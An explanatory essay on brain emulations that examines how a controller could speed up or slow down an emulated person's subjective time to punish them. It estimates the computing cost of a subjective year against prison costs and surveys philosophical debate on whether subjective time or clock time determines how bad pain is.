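# Subjective time manipulation and simulated punishment of emulated minds

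## Brain emulations and control over how fast they live

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, but philosophers and economists have written about the idea for decades, partly because whoever runs the computer would control how fast the emulated person lives, which nobody can do to a biological person. Suppose an emulated bookkeeper refuses an order at nine o'clock. Her employer could cut her off from the office and speed up the hardware so that she spends a year alone by 9:01, and then ask again.

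To give an emulated bookkeeper a year of experience in one minute, the hardware would have to run her 525,600 times faster than a human brain runs. The controller, meaning whoever sets that speed, might be her employer, but could just as easily be the owner of the machine, a state, or a thief with a stolen file. A controller who worried about a strike could run the whole workforce a thousand times slower than human speed, so that the workers had only about ten minutes to talk during a week in the outside world. A controller could also keep a simulated hell (a virtual environment built to make its inhabitants suffer) and let everyone know it was there, which could be useful as a threat even if most people were never sent there. Speeding up, slowing down and standing threats are separate uses of the same control, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

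### What an emulation is and how someone would make one

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches the brain's outputs by any means that work, while an emulation produces the same outputs through the same internal causal steps, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters a great deal for punishment, because the bookkeeper's employer is relying on the bookkeeper's own fears and memory of the past year, which even a good imitation of her prose lacks.

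Making an emulation would start with a scan. Technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its errors. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The connectome omits, among other things, the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Modellers have to get these from recordings of living brains or guess.

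The next stage is the model, a set of equations for every neuron and synapse. One of the simplest, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed models track individual ion channels and divide each cell into compartments. No one knows how much of this detail a faithful emulation needs, so Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power for one human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. Finally, a computer steps through the equations and connects the model to a virtual or robotic body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

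At any instant such an emulation is a very long list of numbers, including the voltage in each neuron and the strength of each synapse, and this is the source of the controller's power. Saving the list makes a backup. Loading the backup on another machine starts a copy with the same memories up to the time of the backup. If the employer had copied the bookkeeper at nine o'clock and isolated only one of the two, both would remember breakfast, but only the isolated one would remember the year of isolation. If the computer stops updating the list, the emulation pauses, and when the updates resume it has no experience of the gap.

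By late 2026 nobody had emulated any animal to this standard. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models on ten dimensions and found none that did well on all of them. Work on the fruit fly is the most advanced. Researchers have mapped the entire brain and nerve cord of a male fly, which contain 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Philip Shiu and colleagues used an earlier map of a female brain to build a 2024 model that was right on 91% of 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. In September 2026 hobbyists posted videos of the male fly's brain playing video games. Mineault looked for the code behind them, found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Work on fish and mice was less advanced when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed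 it in 2025. Several larval zebrafish brains had been imaged but were still being reconstructed, and the mouse work covered a single cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. The human work also covered a cubic millimetre, in which people had fully checked 104 cells. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades" away. Stanford plans to build a digital twin of the human brain, which involves five years of data collection, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its feasibility.

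Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needs of two kinds of whole-brain model, both of which leave out the long-term changes in synapses that store memories. A human emulation built that way might be able to suffer, but it could not remember a year of isolation afterwards or a warning from the day before. Anyone who wanted to discipline an emulation would need a more complete model than those estimates cover.

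### Speed factor, clock time and subjective time

A computer usually advances a brain model in small fixed steps, each typically covering a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, so ten thousand steps make up one second of the emulation's life. The emulation runs at human speed if the hardware computes ten thousand steps per second of real time, and a thousand times faster if it computes ten million. The equations are the same at both speeds and do not depend on how long the computer takes between steps.

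The *speed factor* is the number of seconds an emulation lives through per second outside. *Clock time* is time by an ordinary clock outside the emulation, like the single minute between the bookkeeper's refusal and the second request. *Subjective time* is the amount of life the emulation gets through, and the three are related by

subjective time = speed factor × clock time.

An emulation running at a speed factor of 1,000 lives through nearly six weeks in an hour of clock time, while one running at 0.001 lives through less than nine hours in a year.

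So far the real numbers are all on the slow side. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion neurons, the human total, which ran on about 14,000 graphics processors between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. That is a speed factor of roughly 0.01, and a year of brain activity would have occupied the machine for somewhere between 65 and 119 years. (It was not an emulation either, since Lu and colleagues inferred its wiring from medical brain scans and not from a connectome.)

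Running at high speed would isolate a person even if the controller let her communicate freely. At the bookkeeper's speed factor, she would experience a two-month wait for a reply that took a colleague ten seconds. Nobody at human speed could keep her company, and she would have nothing to see or do unless the controller also ran a virtual environment, or other emulations, at her speed.

Changing the speed factor is different from changing how time feels. A dull afternoon drags, and some drugs make minutes seem like hours, while the brain runs at its usual rate. *Felt duration* is how long an experience feels while someone is having it, and it can differ from subjective time in anybody, emulated or not. If a drug makes an afternoon feel like a week, the person has still done only an afternoon's thinking, whereas an emulation that lived through a week of subjective time in that afternoon could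 have done a week's worth.

A change of speed would also be undetectable to an emulation with no view of an outside clock, because it scales every process in the model equally, including whatever the brain uses to judge intervals. A controller might combine the two methods, running an emulation fast and also adjusting its simulated chemistry so that every hour felt longer, or might alter its memory of how long the ordeal had lasted. Unlike a change of speed, changes to chemistry or memory alter the model itself and require some understanding of how the brain produces a sense of time.

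### Whether an emulation would be conscious

All of this harms the bookkeeper only if she experiences it, so the moral concern assumes that a faithful emulation would be conscious. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose that mental states depend on the right computational structures and processes, so a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious whether it ran on silicon or anything else. They also propose that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. On this view, running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience, and running it twice produces twice as much. They offer both propositions tentatively, without officially endorsing them, and someone who accepts the one about consciousness could still dispute the one about speed.

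John Searle's 1980 argument, which Bostrom and Shulman cite among the views they reject, is aimed at this kind of machine. Searle imagined a man operating the valves on an enormous system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When the man opens the right valves in the right order, correct answers in Chinese come out. The man understands no Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the pipes did. Just as a computer model of a rainstorm makes nothing wet, he argued, the pipes reproduce the formal pattern of the firing neurons but lack the properties of real neurons that cause understanding.

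The usual answer to Searle is that thinking may be more like arithmetic than rain, since a simulated addition is a real addition. David Chalmers, whom Bostrom and Shulman cite in support, gives a more elaborate answer. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, so that the person's behaviour and reports never change. If experience disappeared along the way, the person would at some point sincerely describe vivid pain while feeling little or none of it. That would be very strange, but that doesn't make it impossible, and Searle could accept it. The problem with Searle's own position is that he never identifies the causal power that neurons have and pipes lack. No experiment looks likely to settle the matter, because a faithful emulation would insist that it was conscious whichever side was right.

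Experts in one survey leaned towards Bostrom and Shulman. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in philosophy, AI research, forecasting and related fields how likely it was that some brain simulation could, in principle, have subjective experience. The median answer was 88%. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously. They also cite a 2020 survey of philosophers of mind in which functionalism about consciousness, the family of views most compatible with conscious emulations, was the most popular position, but only about 36% accepted or leaned towards it.

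Someone who grants the assumption still has to know that a given emulation is faithful, and lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of that. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring map to a simulated fly body, using a trained neural network to translate between the two. The result walked like a real fly but was, in their words, "biologically meaningless".

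If Searle is right, the year the bookkeeper spends alone is no worse for anyone than a year of weather simulation. The strategic questions would remain, though, because a faithful emulation would still plead, bargain and give in to threats as the original person would if frightened. A controller interested only in obedience would not need to know whether the emulation was conscious.

### An economy of emulated workers

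Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes in detail a society in which controllers might have reason to use these powers. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, assumes cheap emulations, competitive markets and light regulation, and applies standard economics and other social science. A firm that can train one worker and copy that worker a million times has little reason to pay any of them much, so wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task. They work perhaps twelve hours of a subjective day, mostly in virtual offices and typically at around a thousand times human speed. Hanson does not expect them to be miserable, because they need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain, and their shared virtual spaces rule out direct violence. Slavery is possible but not very profitable, because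 wages are already so close to the cost of the hardware that an owner saves little by not paying them. Emulations worry more about theft, and most go to some lengths to prevent someone from stealing a copy of them and torturing it or putting it to work. Hanson also takes the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed, a range that includes the bookkeeper's year in a minute.

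## How fast an emulation could run and what a year of punishment would cost

The bookkeeper's year in a minute needs a speed factor of 525,600. At a factor of 1,000, the typical speed in Hanson's economy, the same year would take eight hours and 46 minutes, so her employer could start it in the evening and ask again in the morning. At a factor of a million it would take 32 seconds, and a thousand years would take under nine hours. (The philosopher Rebecca Roache has discussed a thousand-year sentence of this sort.)

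### Why a fast year might cost no more than a slow one

AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* uses two emulations, Anna and Ben, to explain the cost of speed. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, her hardware must perform twice as many operations every second, and it costs about twice as much. Her memories take up no more space than his, so storage costs the same for both, though for very slow minds it becomes the main expense.

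Suppose that hardware for one emulation at human speed rents for k dollars an hour. At a speed factor of s the rent is k × s dollars an hour, but a subjective year now takes only 8,760/s hours. The year costs

(k × s) × (8,760 / s) = 8,760 × k

and the speed factor cancels out. A year of punishment costs the same whether it takes a year or a minute, and all the employer gets for running the bookkeeper faster is an earlier answer. If punishing emulations turns out to be cheap, it will be because computing is cheap and because an emulation needs no guards, buildings or food.

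The speed factor cancels only if cost is proportional to speed. Hanson expects this to hold for slow-downs of up to a million times as well as for speed-ups, and explains why in a chapter called *Scales*. A brain does many slow things at once, which leaves a lot of room for faster hardware. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second. Signals in circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, which is one million to 300 million times faster. Neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in one and a half trillionths of a second. If a program needed 10,000 of those switching times to work out whether a neuron fires, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain.

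The figure of 10,000 is only an example, since nobody knows how many steps a faithful model of a neuron would need. The switching time is a record for individual components, whereas whole processors run at a few gigahertz. At that speed, 10,000 cycles take a few microseconds, so the same argument gives a speed-up of several thousand.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions. They say that at low speeds, speed would rise almost in proportion to added hardware, but that each further increase would cost more as speeds approach the limits of technology. They cite Hanson for the near-linear part, so it is not independent support. If running a year in a minute falls in the expensive range, the employer pays extra for speed and could avoid this by waiting overnight.

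### How many operations a subjective year takes

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, published by the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, estimates the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at several levels of detail. Three of these levels cover most of the disputed range.

The simplest of the three models needs 10^15 operations a second. It divides the brain into 100 million populations of roughly a thousand neurons each and updates the connections between populations a hundred times a second. It does not represent individual synapses, which probably hold much of what the bookkeeper remembers. The next model represents every neuron and synapse, and the roadmap gives its requirement as 10^18. That figure looks ten times too low, because the inputs in the roadmap's own table (10^15 connections with ten operations each, a thousand times a second) come to 10^19, but the difference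 is small compared with the other uncertainties. The third model needs 10^22 because it also divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments and tracks the electrical state of each one. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) reports that Sandberg and Bostrom considered 10^18 to 10^25 the most likely requirement, a range that excludes the simplest model.

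People who want a low number often turn to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by any method, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 would be needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to looking at a steel bridge and asking how many bricks would do the same work. The estimate explicitly leaves out consciousness and continuity of personal identity. A machine that met this standard could keep the books as well as the bookkeeper does, but it might not remember her childhood or share her fears, and an employer who punished it would not necessarily be punishing her. For an emulation, 10^15 is better read as an optimistic lower figure than as a central estimate.

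A subjective year contains about 31.5 million seconds, so it takes roughly 3 × 10^22 operations at the lowest rate, 3 × 10^25 at the middle one and 3 × 10^29 at the highest. Cost estimates based on these figures will therefore also vary by a factor of ten million. Sandberg complained in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) that calculations of this kind "will give you any answer you want". The physicist Lawrence Krauss had estimated that a computer would need ten terawatts to match a brain, and Sandberg found that Krauss must have assumed about 4 × 10^20 operations a second, more than most estimates.

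### Prices in 2026 and the cost of a prisoner

The Nvidia H100, a chip that companies rent mostly for AI work, performs about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second at its peak, which matches the lowest estimate. In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour to rent one, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, a year costs about $24,000. Holding an American federal prisoner for a year cost an average of $47,162 in fiscal 2024, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Annual Determination of Average Cost of Incarceration Fee (COIF)* (2025).

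| Operations per second | Operations in a subjective year | Cost at $2.74 per H100-hour | Fall in the price of computing needed to match a prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3 × 10^22 | $24,000 | none |
| 10^18 | 3 × 10^25 | $24 million | about 500-fold |
| 10^22 | 3 × 10^29 | $240 billion | about 5-million-fold |

On the most favourable assumption about the brain, an emulated year costs the same as a prison year when an H100 rents for $5.38 an hour. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's price for reserved H100s at $5.97, and at that rate the emulated year would cost about $52,000. The two therefore cost about the same in 2026. On the middle assumption, an emulated year costs as much as imprisoning 500 people for a year.

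These figures also assume that the chips spend all their time on useful arithmetic, which they would not. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that memory and the links between chips can slow a brain simulation, and that both improve more slowly than raw computing power. Lu and colleagues' 86-billion-neuron model allows a rough check. It ran on about 14,000 processors and would have needed 65 to 119 years to simulate a year of brain activity. If each processor had cost as much to use as an H100, that run would have cost between $22 billion and $40 billion. The processors were not H100s, and better software might lower the cost, but the estimate is still about a thousand times higher than the table's middle row, for a model far cruder than an emulation.

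It is hard to say how soon the price might fall to the cost of a prisoner. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that computing per dollar grew tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. On those trends, the middle estimate would match the cost of a prisoner in 10 to 17 years, and the high estimate in 25 to 43. But the fast end of their range has proved too optimistic. It implied that a million dollars would buy 10^18 operations a second by 2019, but at the 2020 chip prices Carlsmith quotes, that capacity would have cost about $100 million.

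Rents have also risen recently. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that between October 2024 and November 2026 the median hourly rent rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for the H100's group. Newer chips do more work in an hour, so the cost of an operation may have risen less than the rent or even fallen, and two years of strong demand are a poor guide to the next twenty. Over a longer period, the cost has clearly fallen. In 2012, when Sotala was writing, a volunteer network of 290,000 computers could reach around 10^15 operations a second, about what one H100 delivers at lower numerical precision.

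The comparison with prison is also uneven because the Federal Bureau of Prisons calculates its average cost by dividing nearly everything its facilities spend by the number of days its inmates serve. That average includes staff and buildings the Bureau would pay for even if it had one prisoner fewer, whereas an extra emulation needs its own share of computing. But much of a prison's spending goes toward keeping people apart from everyone else, and a controller can do that to an emulation by pausing it. The controller needs to pay for computing only if it wants the emulation to live through the sentence.

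### Limits on speed

At the lowest estimate, half a million H100s have enough combined arithmetic capacity to simulate the bookkeeper's year in a minute, but they could not run it that fast because each step of the calculation depends on the one before. Even the coarse model, with its hundred updates per second of brain activity, would have to finish an update every 19 billionths of a second, less time than an H100 takes to fetch a number from its main memory. A model with the more usual steps of a tenth of a millisecond would have to finish each one in about a third of the chip's clock cycle. Simulating a year in a minute would need a different kind of hardware, probably with memory and arithmetic built into the same small circuits.

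Adding more chips cannot get round this. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, n processors speed up a program by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the fraction of the program that can run in parallel. If f is 99.9%, the speed-up cannot exceed a thousandfold, however many processors are used. A speed-up of 525,600 over one chip would require the part that cannot run in parallel to be less than two millionths of the work. Brains are highly parallel, so most of the work should divide well, but the processors still have to exchange messages. The 2008 roadmap describes a simulation of 22 million neurons on an IBM supercomputer. The simulation's speed grew in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but at 8,192 it showed 23% overhead. Sandberg and Bostrom did not think the slowness of such simulations pointed to a deeper barrier, because researchers tend to choose models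 big enough to fill the machine they have. That seems fair for speeds near the human one, but it is weaker support for speeds half a million times higher.

The speed of light limits the hardware's size. At a speed factor of 525,600, light travels about 57 centimetres in a subjective millisecond, and a signal in a circuit board travels about half that. The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal the length of a human brain, about 15 centimetres, in just over a millisecond. To match them, the two ends of such a connection could be at most about 36 centimetres apart, so the machine could be a little over twice as long as the brain. Slower fibres would allow longer distances, and *Scales* points out that smaller hardware would permit proportionally higher speeds.

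The same limit applies to conversation. Hanson calculates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. At the bookkeeper's speed that distance shrinks to about 29 metres, so anyone questioning her or keeping her company during the year would have to run in the same building.

Small machines are hard to cool. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so half a million of them would draw about 370 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station, and nobody could pack that into a space 36 centimetres across. More efficient chips would help, but perhaps not enough. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and hardware that matched its efficiency would still give off more than ten megawatts when running a subjective year in a minute. If the energy per operation is the same, a subjective year produces the same total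 heat at any speed, but at this speed all of it has to be removed within a minute. Hanson proposes reversible computing, in which circuits are designed to recover most of the energy in each operation, together with cooling pipes that fill about half the volume of a city. *Scales* concedes that if energy and cooling are expensive, the highest speed at which cost stays proportional to speed could be lower than a million times human speed.

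Running the year overnight, at a factor of 1,000, avoids most of these problems. The machine could be over a hundred metres across, and hardware as efficient as a brain would give off 20 kilowatts of heat, about as much as ten electric kettles. The employer would have to wait until morning but, if costs are proportional, would pay the same as for a faster run.

### Surroundings and company

The bookkeeper's virtual environment adds to the cost, even if it is only a blank cell. The 2008 roadmap estimates that convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second at human speed, and a detailed simulated body on the order of a hundred trillion more. At a speed factor of 525,600, both rates are 525,600 times higher, but a subjective year lasts only one minute, so the cost per subjective year again stays the same.

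Whether that cost matters depends on the brain estimate. If the brain needs 10^15 operations a second, simulating surroundings at 5 × 10^14 adds half as much again, or $12,000 on top of $24,000 for the year. The addition is only 0.05% if the brain needs 10^18. In either case, an empty room is cheaper than a furnished one, because nothing in it moves and the computer can reuse the same picture. For a room two metres each way, roughly a small cell, the roadmap estimates that a full simulation of sound would take up to 16 trillion operations a second, and a silent room would need less. Pain would add very little to the cost, since the computer would only have to switch on the simulated pain receptors.

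Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish convincing surroundings from adequate ones, which give an emulation just enough input to work with. They thought a person could probably adapt to adequate surroundings but would find them confining or unstimulating, and that convincing ones might be necessary only if someone cared about the emulation's long-term mental well-being. If a controller buys only the minimum needed to keep the bookkeeper running, the bookkeeper is already in something close to solitary confinement.

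Whichever estimate is right, company is the expensive part. A cellmate with a mind of its own is another emulation and doubles the cost, as does a guard or interrogator who stays for the whole year. Hanson expects that intelligent characters would usually cost too much even for the virtual worlds in which emulations relax. An empty room is therefore the cheapest punishment, and a controller could choose it just to save money. But a library of books and films would add almost nothing to the cost of a year, so an employer who left the bookkeeper without one would be doing it on purpose, not to save money.

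### What else the hardware could do

A controller who owns the machines pays no rent but loses what they would have earned. During the bookkeeper's minute, the same computing could have run 525,600 bookkeepers at human speed. In a working market, the rental price already includes this loss, because the owner could have rented the hardware to someone else at that price. The loss is larger when no spare hardware is available to rent and the punishment displaces work worth more than the rent.

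In Hanson's economy, most wages are no more than about four times the cost of the hardware, so punishing an emulation for a year usually costs between a quarter of a year's wages and a full year's wages. Cheaper computing would not change this ratio much, because wages would fall along with the cost of punishment. An employer facing one refusal would probably find it much cheaper to load the previous day's backup of the bookkeeper and ask her differently.

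Punishment is more affordable when it is shorter or when the controller has other income. An hour of subjective time costs $2.74 at the lowest estimate and $2,740 at the middle one. A state could pay for a year out of taxes, as it does for prisons, and a wealthy human owner might hardly notice the expense. Firms with machines idle overnight would give up little by using them, and a thief who ran a stolen copy on hijacked computers would pay nothing.

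## Whether a year of pain lived in a minute is as bad as a year of pain

A year of punishment costs roughly the same to run at any speed, but it might not do the same harm. Suppose the employer keeps the bookkeeper in steady pain for a subjective year, which takes one minute by the office clock. She would remember a year of pain. Philosophers disagree about whether the minute or the year determines how bad the punishment was for her.

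### Why subjective time seems to be what counts

The usual reference for the subjective view is *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 book chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They imagine an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain, so that one second outside is about 17 minutes of its life. They ask whether, if a fast AI and a human were both in pain, it would be more urgent to help the AI, because each second of delay would mean more pain for it. They ask a similar question about prison sentences. Their *principle of subjective rate of time* implies that helping the AI would be more urgent, because wherever the length of an experience matters in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts".

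They state this principle without arguing for it. As they use the term, subjective time depends on how fast the mind runs, not on how long something seems to take.

Shulman and Bostrom later used the principle to argue that digital minds could get far more life out of a given amount of money than humans can, by paying to run faster. They cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky for the claim that subjective time is the right measure of the well-being gained, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky had not defended it. The principle fits Bostrom and Shulman's proposition, also tentative, that running a computation faster does not change the experience. Rethink Priorities (2020) applied the idea to animals and concluded that songbirds and honey bees in pain probably suffer more per minute than comparable animals with slower experience.

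Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) argues that two pains that feel exactly alike are equally bad, even if one takes five minutes and the other takes ten, because the value of an experience in itself depends only on what it is like to have it. Vacchablogga considers the objection that ten minutes of pain is more pain than five, and replies that more pain is worse only if everything else is equal, which it isn't here because time passes at different rates for the sufferer in the two cases.

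In *Subjective Duration*, Lee (2013) describes a forced choice between two sessions of pain, both an hour long by the clock and equally intense throughout. In one of them, all your neural processing will run at double speed. Lee thinks common sense would choose the normal-speed session, because the fast hour would be just like two ordinary hours of the same pain. Lee would give the same verdict even if the subjectively shorter pain lasted considerably longer by the clock, leaving aside the inconvenience of losing more of the day.

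Oddly, Lee then rejects what looks like the natural explanation, that every stretch of experience has its own felt length. On Lee's view, an experience has only the length it seems to have had when the person looks back on it. Lee accepts that this leaves no straightforward way to say how much pain someone had, so the example shows that the intuition is strong but gives no reason to trust it.

### Judged duration and felt duration

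The most developed case against counting subjective time is Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* (*Noûs*, 2025). Mogensen argues that if two pains are equally intense, last equally long by the clock and are alike in every other way that matters, one is no worse just because it feels longer. Mogensen mainly challenges anyone who thinks subjective time counts to explain why, and does not argue directly for the obvious alternative of counting clock time.

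Mogensen first separates felt duration from *judged duration*, which is how long a person believes an experience lasted. Someone who is in pain for six minutes, but believes before, during and after that it lasts only five, is no better off for the mistake. So a controller could not do a year's worth of harm by giving the bookkeeper one minute of pain and a false memory of the rest, though the memory itself might distress her.

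If subjective length matters, then, it has to be something in the experience itself, and it is hard to say what. Psychologists have asked people how fast time seems to be passing and tested how well they estimate the length of a sound. The answers were unrelated for sounds of up to half a minute, but related for longer ones. Some people who report that time flew may not have felt it pass quickly, but only noticed that it was later than they thought.

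There may be no single explanation for why some experiences seem to last longer than others. Lee describes an illusion in which one unusual item in a series of identical flashes or sounds seems to last longer than the rest. If the whole stream of experience stretched at that moment, an unusual sound would make a flickering light seem to flicker more slowly, but experimenters found that it does not. Mogensen also expects different cases to need different explanations, and examines two.

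### Racing thoughts

Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips defend the view Mogensen calls cognitivism. On this view, people are aware of how fast the world is moving compared with their own thoughts, so if their thoughts speed up, the world seems to slow down. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it really took a few seconds. In one study of such emergencies, most of the people interviewed said their thinking sped up. Other researchers tested people during a frightening free fall and found they were no better at telling apart, by sight, events that happened in quick succession, which suggests that the change is in thinking and not in vision.

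If felt duration is nothing more than this, Mogensen sees no reason to care about it. A pain is not worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts are moving quickly relative to events around them. Dread and attention can make a pain worse, but probably by making it more intense, and the comparison is between pains of equal intensity.

Someone might reply that pain also sounds unimportant when a neuroscientist describes it as a pattern of firing neurons, but it still matters. Mogensen answers that this description leaves out how pain feels, which is why people care about it. Cognitivism describes felt duration using things people can notice in their own minds, such as the pace of their thoughts, so it is harder to claim that its description leaves out what matters.

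That seems right about the driver, whose thoughts speed up while everything else carries on as before. But when a controller raises an emulation's speed factor, the pain and the simulated cell speed up along with the thoughts, so nothing around the bookkeeper ever seems slow. The effect of racing thoughts on a pain is therefore a poor guide to whether a year's worth of pain processing is worse than a minute's worth.

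Mogensen also notes that nobody has a unit for amounts of thought. Comparing how much a human and a hummingbird think might be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This is a serious problem for comparisons between species, but a much smaller one for two runs of the same emulation, because the controller can count the steps in each.

### Experience in frames

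The other theory Mogensen examines is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. The naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer suggested this in the nineteenth century, and Carla Merino-Rajme has developed a modern version in which each frame feels like one unit of time.

Some experiments support the idea of frames. People looking at a spinning disc in steady light can see it turn backwards, as wheels sometimes do in films. In another experiment, people watched a stream of vertical lines in which small sideways shifts in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. When the shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together in time. This suggests that the brain had already closed one processing window and opened another. At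 least one reviewer found the evidence for frames unpersuasive.

Even if experience comes in frames, more frames of pain may not be worse. Mogensen points out that some minds could have continuous experience, and that counting experiences gives absurd results for them. If such a mind has only one experience between waking and sleeping, counting implies that eight hours of pain is no worse for it than one second. Anyone who measures pain by counting frames therefore has to explain why the number matters.

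One possible reason is that shorter frames capture peaks of pain that longer frames would average out. Some philosophers think pain becomes disproportionately worse as it becomes more intense. If badness rose with the square of intensity, for example, a moment of pain at 8 followed by a moment at 2 would have a badness of 68, while two moments at the average of 5 would have a badness of 50. But this makes no difference to a steady pain, as Mogensen says. It would also make no difference to a throbbing pain in the bookkeeper's case, because the throbs would speed up with the frames and each frame would cover the same part of a throb as before.

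The other possible reason is that people might be unconscious between frames. Suppose that each burst of experience lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y milliseconds. Pain then fills only x/(x + y) of the time that people ordinarily say they are in pain. If the bursts stay the same length while the gaps shrink, pain fills more of the clock, and once the gaps have gone it fills all of it. The most that closing the gaps can multiply the pain by is

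(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x.

With bursts of 50 milliseconds and gaps of 150, for instance, there could be at most four times as much pain. Nobody knows the real values of x and y, or whether the gaps exist at all. But for the bookkeeper's minute to contain as much pain as an ordinary year, the multiplier would have to be 525,600. A person awake for 16 hours would then be conscious for only about a tenth of a second.

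The calculation also assumes that the bursts stay the same length when experience speeds up. Mogensen knows of no reason to believe this, and for an emulation it would be false. Raising the speed factor shortens the bursts and the gaps by the same proportion, so pain fills the same share of the minute and the multiplier is one. Even if the bursts did stay the same length, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time, so the theory would give no reason to count anything other than clock time.

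### Running one life at several speeds

The arguments so far have targeted felt duration, and a supporter of Bostrom and Yudkowsky could reply that their principle was never about felt duration. Mogensen addresses speed more directly with a thought experiment. Tiny probes record all the neural activity of a woman named Simone from birth to death. After she dies, people use the recording to simulate her life several times on hardware running at different speeds, so that one run finishes in under an hour and another takes decades. Each run performs the same computations and, assuming emulations are conscious, produces the same experiences.

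Many people think it obvious that all of these lives are equally good or bad, at least as far as that depends on how they feel. If they are, clock time cannot be what matters, because it varies enormously between the runs. Mogensen grants that subjective time would be the best explanation if the lives were equal, but sees no good reason to believe that they are.

The usual reason for thinking the two are equally bad is that nobody living Simone's life at one speed could tell it from the same life run at another. Testing this means deciding which moments of one life to compare with which moments of the other. If the moments are matched by clock time, the lives are easy to tell apart, because ten minutes after the start one Simone is a baby and the other is a teenager. Matching them by subjective time makes the lives indistinguishable, but it assumes that subjective time is the right way to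 compare lives, which is the point in dispute.

Mogensen gives a counterexample to a test that might seem fairer, which calls two experiences indistinguishable if there is any way to pair up their moments so that the person could not tell the members of a pair apart. In the example, a mind with a memory only a few milliseconds long exists in constant pain, for one second in one case and two seconds in the other. The function f(t) = 2t pairs every moment of the shorter pain with a moment of the longer one, and the members of each pair feel identical. The two pains are therefore indistinguishable by this test, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

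This is a problem for Vacchablogga's argument, which needs a way to determine when two pains of different lengths feel exactly alike. It is less of a problem for the principle itself. If both minds run at the same speed, the two-second mind has twice as much subjective time, so a supporter of the principle will agree that its pain is worse. If the two-second mind is the one-second mind run at half speed, the supporter will deny that its pain is worse, and the example gives no further reason to think it is.

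Another argument starts from Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, which goes through a sequence of states but doesn't specify how long each state lasts. If minds are such computations, the time a computation takes should make no difference to the mind. Mogensen replies that the argument treats a gap in the model as a fact about minds. Critics have long complained that computational theories of mind leave out time, and defenders usually respond by adding assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. Since experience happens in time, a model without time is presumably incomplete. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on Turing's model alone, though the missing timing could still turn out to be irrelevant to how bad a pain is.

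### Two brains and the gaps between steps

One way to avoid the problem with computation is to leave computers out. Imagine two brains that go through the same physical events in the same order, except that in one of them every signal travels twice as fast and every neuron waits half as long before firing again. Many people would say that the two brains' experiences were equally bad overall, even though one took half the time. This supports the claim that Simone's lives are equal, without assuming that minds are computations.

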